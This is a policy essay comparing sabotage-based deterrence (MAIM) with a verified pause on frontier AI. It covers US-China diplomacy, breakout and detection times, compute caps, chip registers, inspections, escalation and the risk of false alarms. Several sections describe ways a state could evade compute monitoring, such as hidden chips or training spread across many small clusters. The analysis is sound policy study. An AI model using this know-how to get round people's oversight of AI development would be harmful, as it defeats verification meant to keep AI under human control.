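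The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

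Officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that many in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Mythos is probably the closest thing to a test of MAIM's prediction so far, since an American company suddenly had a capability that alarmed Beijing. The known result was a quiet discussion about an emergency channel. China may also have increased its spying or prepared attacks that nobody has reported, but it made no public threat to stop the next model.

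Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the plan for an incident channel. Both governments said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). There was no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both countries would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent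 still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Nothing announced by the end of November limits what either country may build.

The channel does almost nothing to restrain development, but it could be useful under either regime. A government that quickly learned a cyberattack was an accident would be less likely to retaliate, and officials who had worked together on incidents might find it easier to negotiate limits later.

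MAIM's defenders can reply that no state has yet crossed the red line. AI now does a growing share of AI research, but people still direct it. If no state has crossed the line, the lack of sabotage is what MAIM would predict.

This answer is consistent with everything that has happened, but so is the view that no deterrence exists. Rivals would leave each other's AI projects alone whether they were waiting for a recursion before attacking or never intended to attack. Governments warning each other about recursion, or companies changing their plans for fear of a foreign attack, would help distinguish the two. Neither has happened in public. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is an odd thing to announce if it expects that work to attract sabotage.

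## What each regime has to detect

A government that wanted to stop OpenAI's automated researcher would have to find out that the system was running, and find out early enough to interfere. Barnett and Scher give the general condition for a standoff based on sabotage, which is that countries must detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one of them can break out. Members of a pause also need time to act against a cheat, so the same condition applies to them:

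time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

### Six months or three weeks

Suppose China's intelligence services need two months to discover an American recursion and convince the country's leaders that it is real. If the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, the leaders have four months left. They could try a cyberattack, see whether it worked, and still have time for something more drastic. If the recursion takes three weeks, the leaders are convinced more than five weeks after superintelligence arrives, too late to prevent it.

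Nobody can rule out either case, but the three-week one requires either a much larger speed-up or a start much closer to superintelligence. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, six months of recursion would cover five years of ordinary progress. Doing the same in three weeks would take an almost ninetyfold speed-up. Alternatively, a tenfold speed-up would be enough if superintelligence were only about seven months of ordinary research away when the recursion started. The three-week case therefore becomes more likely as ordinary research advances, and MAIM allows that research.

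Four months may also be less time than it sounds, because two months into a tenfold recursion the developer would have made about twenty months of progress and could use its new models to look for spies and intruders.

Abecassis of MIRI notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would happen too fast for outsiders to detect and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. But these are forecasts of something that has never happened, and governments would have to choose a policy before knowing whether the forecasts were right.

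A government that took the three-week case seriously would want to act before a recursion began. If it acted on a step six months earlier, the same two-month lag would leave it more than four and a half months to respond. That step would have to be visible to outsiders, and developers would have to be unable to skip it.

### What spies could miss

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. A government might see a threat where there is none. For example, Washington might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that a bid for superintelligence was under way, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing programme, which could start a needless war. A government might also miss a real threat, such as a powerful new model design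 that its spies never hear about, and that could let a rival build superintelligence.

Arnold expects such mistakes partly because governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and datacenters are easier to track than better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek had developed it for much less than American companies spent on their leading models, so anyone judging the company by its hardware would have underestimated it.

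AI research might also speed up suddenly, leaving less time for spying and for interpreting what the spies find. The work is also spread across at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, since American labs have lax security and China's government watches people closely enough to catch many foreign spies. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some information, although a company can always keep its best model private.

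Spying can make matters worse, too. An agent who copies files to learn how advanced a project is may give their own government what it needs to catch up, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Either government might also spread false information to make its own AI look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, since the alternative may be a race with the same poor visibility and fewer precautions. It gives much less support to the claim that mutual threats would hold superintelligence back, because a recursion that nobody notices in time would go ahead.

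Arnold's DeepSeek example is less of a problem for a pause. Chip counts are a poor guide to how good a model is, but training R1 took about four times the computation that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. Inspectors in DeepSeek's datacenters could have stopped the run without understanding its algorithms.

### When assistance becomes a recursion

On paper, a recursion is clearly different from research in which AI assists people, but AI companies are moving gradually from assistance towards autonomy.

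In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so outsiders should treat the figures as rough.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The intern can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but people direct it and set the company's priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

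Neither company is running a recursion by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it is much harder to say when one would be. A company could let AI lead 95% of its research and keep a few people to approve the plans, and Chinese officials might reasonably think the approvals made no difference.

The share of research that AI leads is also a poor measure of how fast the research is going. Suppose, very roughly, that AI does its share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

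| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The first 50 points only double the pace. Going from 80% to 90% also doubles it, and the next nine points multiply it by ten. Real research would speed up less, because experiments need time and chips and people need time to supervise the AI. But the calculation suggests that much of the acceleration could come near the end, through steps that looked no bigger than earlier ones. A rival waiting for an unmistakable jump might see an index rise by only a few points, or might see nothing, since a company would probably stop publishing the index if high scores invited sabotage.

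Abecassis compares this kind of progress to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response to any one of them. He doubts that a red line at a particular ability would be easier to police. A company that trains a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. A foreign government would have to judge a new model's abilities from a distance, when even its developers can't reliably predict them and can make the model considerably more capable after its main training.

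Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Laws use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and still affect how people behave. They propose that governments start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in continuing talks, but accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would not work.

A vague red line can hold back more development than a precise one, because a company that doesn't know whether China will tolerate 60% automation may stop at 40%. But a vague line also leaves more to a government's judgement without giving the government more evidence. A court deciding what was reasonable hears evidence from both sides first, whereas under MAIM a government has to find out what its rival is doing as well as decide whether to accept it.

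### Threats that depend on inspections

Inspections could provide much of that evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because China can't credibly threaten to respond to an American recursion unless it can detect one, and it may not be able to do so without the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure.

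One way out, he suggests, would be for China to demand inspections and, if Washington refused, threaten ordinary datacenters or targets outside the AI industry instead. Abecassis points out that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that anyone who obtained inspections this way would have to check very carefully that they were genuine.

The circle seems looser than Abecassis suggests, because a threat can start from incomplete information. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. If they are right, China could begin with an imprecise threat based on rough intelligence. A poorly informed rival may be more frightening than a well-informed one, since it might attack a harmless datacenter by mistake. That risk would give the datacenter's owner a good reason to let inspectors in.

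An owner with something to hide would refuse inspection and hope the refusal looked like ordinary commercial secrecy. It might well, since AI companies guard their code from one another. Threats would therefore probably lead to some inspections, but mainly of projects that didn't need stopping. Those inspections would still help, because rivals could concentrate their spies on the owners who had refused.

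States could also agree to smaller measures. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, and Barnett and Scher mention it as a precedent for making a sabotage regime more stable. They also suggest a ban on putting datacenters in bunkers or on submarines. Such measures would show where the chips were but reveal little about what the AIs were doing.

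### Limits on compute

Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would mostly watch computing power, which is easier to measure than autonomy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the original draft's limits, including a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a requirement that clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips be in monitored facilities.

The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. An H100 can in theory perform nearly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Suppose that it manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful ones during training, or about 40% of its rated speed. The time needed to reach the training limit is then

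10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) seconds

Sixteen chips would need about five years. (Even at their full rated speed, which is unrealistic, they would need two years.) A thousand chips would need 29 days.

Larger sites are faster but easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well outsiders could detect datacenters of different sizes. The table combines its findings with the arithmetic above and assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the site.

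| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | About 9½ months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Cooling equipment far too big for the building, which satellites can usually spot |
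| 100,000 | 7 hours | A site that would be difficult to conceal even on purpose |

Satellites would probably miss the thousand-chip site, and with a two-month detection lag its owner would finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. But a single run just over the limit would not produce superintelligence. A run 100 times larger would take the same site almost eight years, giving inspectors many more chances to find it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave this margin, which would shrink as algorithms improved.

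A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals, including one by Andrea Miotti and his colleagues, that would prohibit training only above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A thousand hidden chips would need nearly 80 years to reach that limit, and even 100,000 would need more than nine months, so inspectors could ignore small sites. But companies could legally train models with a thousand times more computation than MIRI would allow, and nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

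### Registers, inspections and hidden sites

Verifying a limit on compute involves tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that the proposals concentrate on known chips. The reviewers are fairly optimistic about monitoring known chips and tracking new ones, but much less so about finding undeclared ones.

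New chips are easier to track because few companies make them or their parts. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could stop production at any factory whose chips inspectors couldn't track.

Under MIRI's draft, each government would keep a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

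Inspectors can check what known chips are doing by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring a datacenter's power use and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. Not all of these methods are ready, and Koopmanschap and Barten say some problems remain unsolved. But inspectors don't need methods that always work, since chips they couldn't check would have to be off.

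Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar tools, chiefly to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. For example, a chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks. It could then switch itself off if someone smuggled it into the wrong country.

They also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters, but this seems true only of large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise datacenters. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample is small, but cooling towers could plausibly explain the result, since datacenters above about that size tend to use them and small buildings rarely do.

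Electricity records don't reliably show whether a site is running AI chips either. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out from offices and shops, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A site with 100 H100s wouldn't stand out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power.

Sales records also leave a gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A secret thousand-chip site would need only a tenth of one percent of those. If a government were deliberately hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Their analysis relies on public research, though, and intelligence agencies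 may do better.

Hidden chips are a serious weakness in a pause, but they probably wouldn't make it fail. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. Deterrence has the same problem, since a government that can hide 50,000 chips from inspectors who have a register of chips could presumably hide them from spies who lack one.

### Training across many small sites

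A government could also avoid building a large site. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s would contain just over 1,000 chips and cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. Each cluster would be small enough to stay outside monitored facilities. If the clusters could train a model together as efficiently as a single datacenter, they would reach the limit in 29 days.

They would almost certainly take longer, because large training runs normally rely on very fast connections between chips. But developers can now do some training over slower connections, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect will make limits on compute harder to maintain.

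MIRI's draft would count chips as one cluster if their owner networked them to work on the same job, even if the chips were in different places. It also limits the memory in an unmonitored cluster to make this sort of training harder. A government that ran the 63 clusters together would clearly be breaking the agreement, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit any of them. They would have to notice the purchases or the traffic between the sites, or hear from someone involved.

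### AI inspectors

AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules. Human inspectors doing the same work would probably see commercial or military secrets and might pass them on. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and Arnold objects that the tools might not exist until AI has already passed critical thresholds. The host government would also have to trust that the system wasn't leaking secrets, and the inspecting government would have to trust that the host hadn't tampered with it.

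A system like this would probably be more useful for detecting a recursion than for enforcing a limit on training. Inspectors can estimate a training run's computation from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. But finding out whether thousands of AIs are doing research on their own requires reading and understanding an enormous amount of work.

### Which regime needs finer knowledge

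Deterrence with a red line at recursion requires more detailed knowledge than a pause does. Rivals have to learn how independently the AIs are working and how quickly they are improving, and they may have to learn it within weeks. Inspectors under a pause would check simpler things, but in many more places, while spies looking for a recursion could concentrate on the few companies with enough chips to run one.

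The ban on research is an exception, since inspectors would have to judge what people were working on. One useful clue would be an unfamiliar method in a training run they monitored, because it would probably mean that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

A pause would also have to start early to keep its advantage. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would begin by distinguishing chips training new models from chips running existing ones, a use that would generally remain legal. This distinction is enough only while existing models can't do AI research on their own. Once they can, inspectors would also have to find out what the models are working on, just as a rival looking for a recursion would.

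Barnett and Scher think that breakout times could then be very short even for a country with limited compute. Countries might have to delete such models and go back to weaker ones, and verifying that they had would be difficult. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, a pause may not remain the easier regime to verify for many more years.

### Moving the red line back to compute

The earlier red line that Abecassis prefers, at chip factories or large datacenters, would be easier to monitor, because satellites can photograph a large datacenter under construction without anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that breakout could take a decade or more if governments also dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them.

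But threats alone could not enforce a limit on training like the one in MIRI's draft. A datacenter with 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days, and a satellite image taken during that run would look much like one taken while the chips were running an existing model for customers. Without inspectors, a rival would have to treat the datacenter itself as the violation. That would be a stricter rule than MIRI's, which lets large datacenters keep running existing models.

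The rule would also come after many large datacenters had already been built. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 datacenters worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Many of them do no AI work, but companies have built a great deal since then. A rival would have to force the owners to shut down existing datacenters, which would probably take much stronger threats than deterring new construction.

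To allow some uses of a datacenter and forbid others, the United States and China would have to tell each other which uses they would accept and let each other's inspectors in. They would then have most of the elements of a negotiated pause, even without a signed agreement. A deterrence regime that drew its red line at compute would therefore tend to be either harsher than a pause or very similar to one, except that each government could change its own red line without asking the other.

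## How each regime behaves when a rival is suspected

Suppose American satellites photograph a huge new datacenter in western China, and an informant claims that AIs inside it are running research without supervision. The informant could be wrong or lying. Under deterrence, the United States would have to decide for itself whether to attack, whereas a pause would let it first demand an explanation and an inspection. Either regime would produce suspicions like this, many of them false, and a mistaken response could start a war.

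### When the alarm is false

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND expected deterrence to work badly at such moments. They argued in their March 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that nobody would know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. In his later essay, Mazarr repeats their conclusion that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

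Mueller argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities. He advises whichever country is leading not to oversell AI's military potential. But he notes that AI companies have more influence over these beliefs than the US government does, and that companies attract investment by promising dramatic results. An analyst in Beijing might therefore struggle to tell whether a company has started a recursion or is only promoting one.

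The owner of a project can raise a false alarm too. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a software bug. James Fearon, in the same collection, points out that armed forces facing constant cyberattacks often can't tell an enemy's interference from their own mistakes. He thinks this could slightly favour peace, because commanders who don't trust their systems will hesitate to start anything complicated. In a standoff that relies on covert sabotage, though, the same confusion would also regularly lead each side to resent the other for accidents.

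Suspicion of a rival would probably lead to few airstrikes. Mueller argues that wars rarely start by accident, because leaders have to choose them and usually dislike knowingly taking large risks. China's leaders might not want to interfere at all, since they could let American companies go first and copy the results. These arguments are less reassuring about cyberattacks, which look cheap and easy to deny, and Mueller warns that small attacks can grow into large wars.

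### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues represents the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both held back than if both raced. MAIM is meant to change the game by making it disastrous for both to race. This requires changing only the last row of the invented scores below, where higher is better.

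| One state | Its rival | First state's score in a Prisoner's Dilemma | First state's score in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 |

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A state that is sure its rival will race does better to give way, scoring 1 instead of 0. Threats of sabotage can therefore produce restraint, which is the aim of MAIM. But each state would still prefer that the other give way, and it can make this more likely by seeming unable to give way itself. It might bury its datacenters, for example, or promise massive retaliation for any attack. If both states do this, neither gives way and both score 0.

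The danger depends on how bad a collision would be. Suppose neither state knows what the other will do, and each races with probability *p*. Neither gains by changing its behaviour when holding back and racing score the same on average:

3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 1/2, so both states race one time in four. If a collision scored −10 instead of 0, *p* would fall to 1/12, and both would race less than one time in a hundred. This effect strengthens nuclear deterrence, because everyone knows how terrible a collision would be. Sabotage under MAIM is meant to stay limited, which would make a collision less terrible but also give leaders less reason to avoid one.

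Threats work only if the other side has a safe alternative. If China's leaders thought the United States would sabotage their AI projects whatever they did, holding back would gain them nothing, while racing might give them AI good enough to block the attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might be similarly desperate.

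### Fortified datacenters and the ABM Treaty

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to harden or hide its datacenters, but its rivals may then think it is preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state kept hardening its project and refusing to negotiate despite milder attacks, others would have "ample confirmation" that its intentions were belligerent.

That seems too confident, because a state with no plan to dominate anyone might also want to protect a very expensive industry from attack. Mueller observes that most ways of protecting AI infrastructure add little to a country's offensive power, so they shouldn't frighten its rivals much. Under MAIM they do frighten rivals, because each side relies on being able to disable the other's projects. Building these protections also puts rivals under time pressure. If a bunker would take three years to finish,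 a government that doubted it could damage the finished bunker would have three years to attack, and would probably be most tempted near the end.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach understandings against such fortification, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one. Neither country could protect its whole population from retaliation, so neither could expect to survive a nuclear war that it started.

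Part of this idea would carry over well, because satellites that could check for missile defence radars could also see a very large bunker under construction. But they couldn't see better software security or spare copies of a model. A ban on those would be hard to enforce and probably unwise, since companies also need them to protect against theft and equipment failure. Mueller adds that the United States would find it difficult to make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many backups, and is mostly privately owned.

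The comparison has a more basic weakness. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed but let each side defend some of its missiles, so it did not make a disarming first strike easier. A ban on fortifying datacenters would keep them easy to destroy in a first strike. The ban might calm a government that feared losing its last chance to stop a rival, but it would do little for one that feared being attacked.

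### Iran's attacks on datacenters in the Gulf

Even a limited attack could escalate if the victim saw it as an attack on the nation. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI datacenters far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. A government that mainly wanted to prevent attacks might build them near cities instead. Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack would be more likely to escalate.

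On 1 March, during the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon confirmed the damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to suppress fires caused further damage.

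The attacks showed that a much weaker country can knock commercial datacenters offline for a long time. Amazon reported progress on repairs in the Emirates within days, but the sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers permanently lost data. The datacenters had guards, fences and alarms to deal with intruders, but these don't protect against drones.

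The drone strikes on Amazon's Emirati datacenters also showed why many small targets are harder to disable than one. Amazon divides these datacenters into three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones knocked out two, more than the system could absorb, but Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and AP described the disruption as localised and limited. A large training run at a single site would be easier to interrupt, although the developer could restart it elsewhere with a saved copy and enough spare chips.

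The attacks are much weaker evidence about MAIM. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Nobody has reported that Iran was trying to stop frontier development, and development continued elsewhere. The attacks also don't show whether bombing a datacenter would start a war, since Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel.

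The drone attacks on datacenters cast some doubt on whether remote siting would be enough to protect civilians. The outages disrupted several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service, Tom's Hardware reported. Building these datacenters in the desert might have protected their neighbours from the drones, but the banks would still have lost service. To keep an attack on AI research from disrupting ordinary life, companies would also have to keep the research away from computers that serve the public.

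Countries don't always treat an attack as the start of a war. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. Syria denied that it was a reactor, Israel said almost nothing for more than a decade, and Syria did not retaliate. This let Syria avoid a war it would have lost. The United States or China might welcome a similar excuse not to retaliate after a small act of sabotage, but neither could stay quiet about burning datacenters on its own territory.

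### States with little AI to lose

Russia, which has little AI of its own to lose, could be the first to act. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's work or stealing its best models.

A state that is losing the race is difficult to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr compare it to a chess player willing to trade a rook for an opponent's queen. Russia would have even less to lose in such a trade. Destroying Russian datacenters would be a poor punishment for the loss of a leading American project, so Washington would have to threaten something else that Russia valued. Carrying out any such threat against another nuclear power would be dangerous.

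A third state could also start a fight between the other two. If Russian hackers secretly disabled an American project during a crisis with China, the United States might blame China. Even if anonymous sabotage can deter, the victim needs to know who did it to avoid retaliating against the wrong country. Mueller thinks better attack tracing is clearly desirable because it would make secret sabotage riskier without threatening anyone.

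### Whether the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame many of these dangers on the race for superintelligence, not on MAIM, as they do with poor visibility. They think that rational states will inevitably escalate unless they take cooperative measures, and that MAIM would make this existing impulse to escalate safer.

Their main tool for this is an escalation ladder that rivals discuss beforehand. If Beijing knew that Washington would start with limited cyberattacks, it would be less likely to mistake one for the opening of a general war. This would probably help, but it would also tell a determined government how much interference to expect before a missile strike. Mueller sees the same problem with explicit red lines, which let an opponent approach them safely, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.

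The defence is convincing if governments would sabotage each other anyway. Mazarr doubts they are close to doing so. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, he writes, while Chinese experts tend to see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could create fears that the race has not yet produced. Even then, MAIM could be safer than an uncontrolled race, but its defenders would also have to show that it was safer than a pause, which would try to end the race.

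Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable than slowing down. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety. Both MAIM and a pause would prolong the period that worries Kreps, but a pause would send in inspectors, who could remove some of the uncertainty.

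### Accusations under a pause

Governments that agreed to a pause would also accuse each other of violations. The complaint procedure in MIRI's draft agreement would give a worried government an option besides attacking or waiting, though it wouldn't create trust.

Inspection can settle a dangerous suspicion quickly once both sides agree to it. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels poorly suited to holding a reactor, so bombing the site would have risked a war without destroying any nuclear facility.

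A real treaty violation need not lead to force. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued for six years, partly in a commission the treaty had created for such disputes. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The superpowers could argue about one radar for six years because it gave the Soviet Union little advantage. That would be much too long for members of an AI pause unless breakout also took years, which is a strong reason for low limits. A cheater could also gain more than it would in a race, because everyone else would have stopped. Governments might protect themselves by keeping researchers and chips ready to resume work, but rivals could easily mistake these precautions for preparations to cheat.

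**Disputed inspections.** MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China block a special inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule: a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. AI powers might be even more reluctant to accept such a rule. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets.

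A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogators in 2004 that he had kept inspectors out partly because he feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. A government might likewise refuse an AI inspection to hide that it had fallen behind. Admitting inspectors does not guarantee safety either. Iraq let them return in November 2002, and they found no revived weapons programme, but the United States invaded four months later. Inspection procedures give leaders time to discover that they are wrong, but leaders who have already decided to attack can ignore the findings.

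**Withdrawal.** A government that announces it is leaving a pause removes much of the doubt about its intentions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and first tested a bomb in October 2006, so other countries had more than three years to respond, though they failed to stop it. An AI power could move much faster. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of its rated speed, could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, roughly 300 times the training limit in MIRI's draft.

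One such run might produce nothing beyond the models that existed before the pause, but other members couldn't count on that, since algorithms might have improved since then. They would be under great pressure to act within weeks, and would know where to find the chips. This could make the first weeks after a withdrawal as tense as any crisis under MAIM. A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring a departing member to leave its chips switched off, under inspection, throughout the notice period. A government in a hurry might break this rule too, but its rivals would see it do so.

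A country outside the agreement has promised nothing and need not admit inspectors. If members suspected it of building superintelligence, they would have to rely on spying, sanctions and finally force, much as they would under MAIM, except that the United States and China would start on the same side. This advantage would shrink if the suspect were a close ally of one of them. It would help little if the suspect were Russia, whose nuclear weapons would make an attack on its datacenters extremely dangerous.

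### Ten years of suspicion

A small annual risk of a mistaken attack can become a large one over time. Suppose each of two states has a 3% chance every year of attacking because of a false alarm, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such attack over ten years is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%. If inspection prevented four in five of these attacks, each state's annual risk would fall to 0.6%, and the ten-year figure to about 11%. These inputs are invented, so the table also shows results for other values of some of them.

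| Situation | Annual risk per state | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, no inspections | 3% | 46% |
| Three states, no inspections | 3% | 60% |
| Two states, inspections settle four alarms in five | 0.6% | 11% |
| Two states, inspections settle half the alarms | 1.5% | 26% |
| Two states, three times as many alarms, inspections settle four in five | 1.8% | 30% |

The last row covers the possibility that a pause would cause more alarms than it prevented. A treaty with detailed limits gives governments more violations to suspect, and inspectors in hundreds of datacenters would find many oddities. Even with three times as many alarms, the pause comes out safer than deterrence without inspections, but it would lose that advantage with more than five times as many.

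"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also recommends inspections, and if these began early, deterrence could have the same low risk as a pause. The calculation therefore favours inspections more clearly than a treaty. A treaty would require states to grant inspectors access from the start, whereas under MAIM rivals would have to obtain it through threats.

Real alarms would not be independent. One frightening mistake might lead governments to install better safeguards, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, or make them quicker to attack next time. The risk also depends on how long each regime lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to last some years, while a pause might have to last decades. At 0.6% a year for each state, the risk of a mistaken attack would reach about 45% after fifty years, roughly the same as in ten years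 of deterrence without inspections.

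## Consent, law and who may decide

A government could be right that a rival's datacenter is a threat and still have no legal right to attack it. A regime's legitimacy depends on whether it is legal, whether the states under it have agreed to it, and whether it treats them fairly. A negotiated pause does better than deterrence on law and consent, at least among its members, but it has its own fairness problem.

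### What the UN Charter forbids

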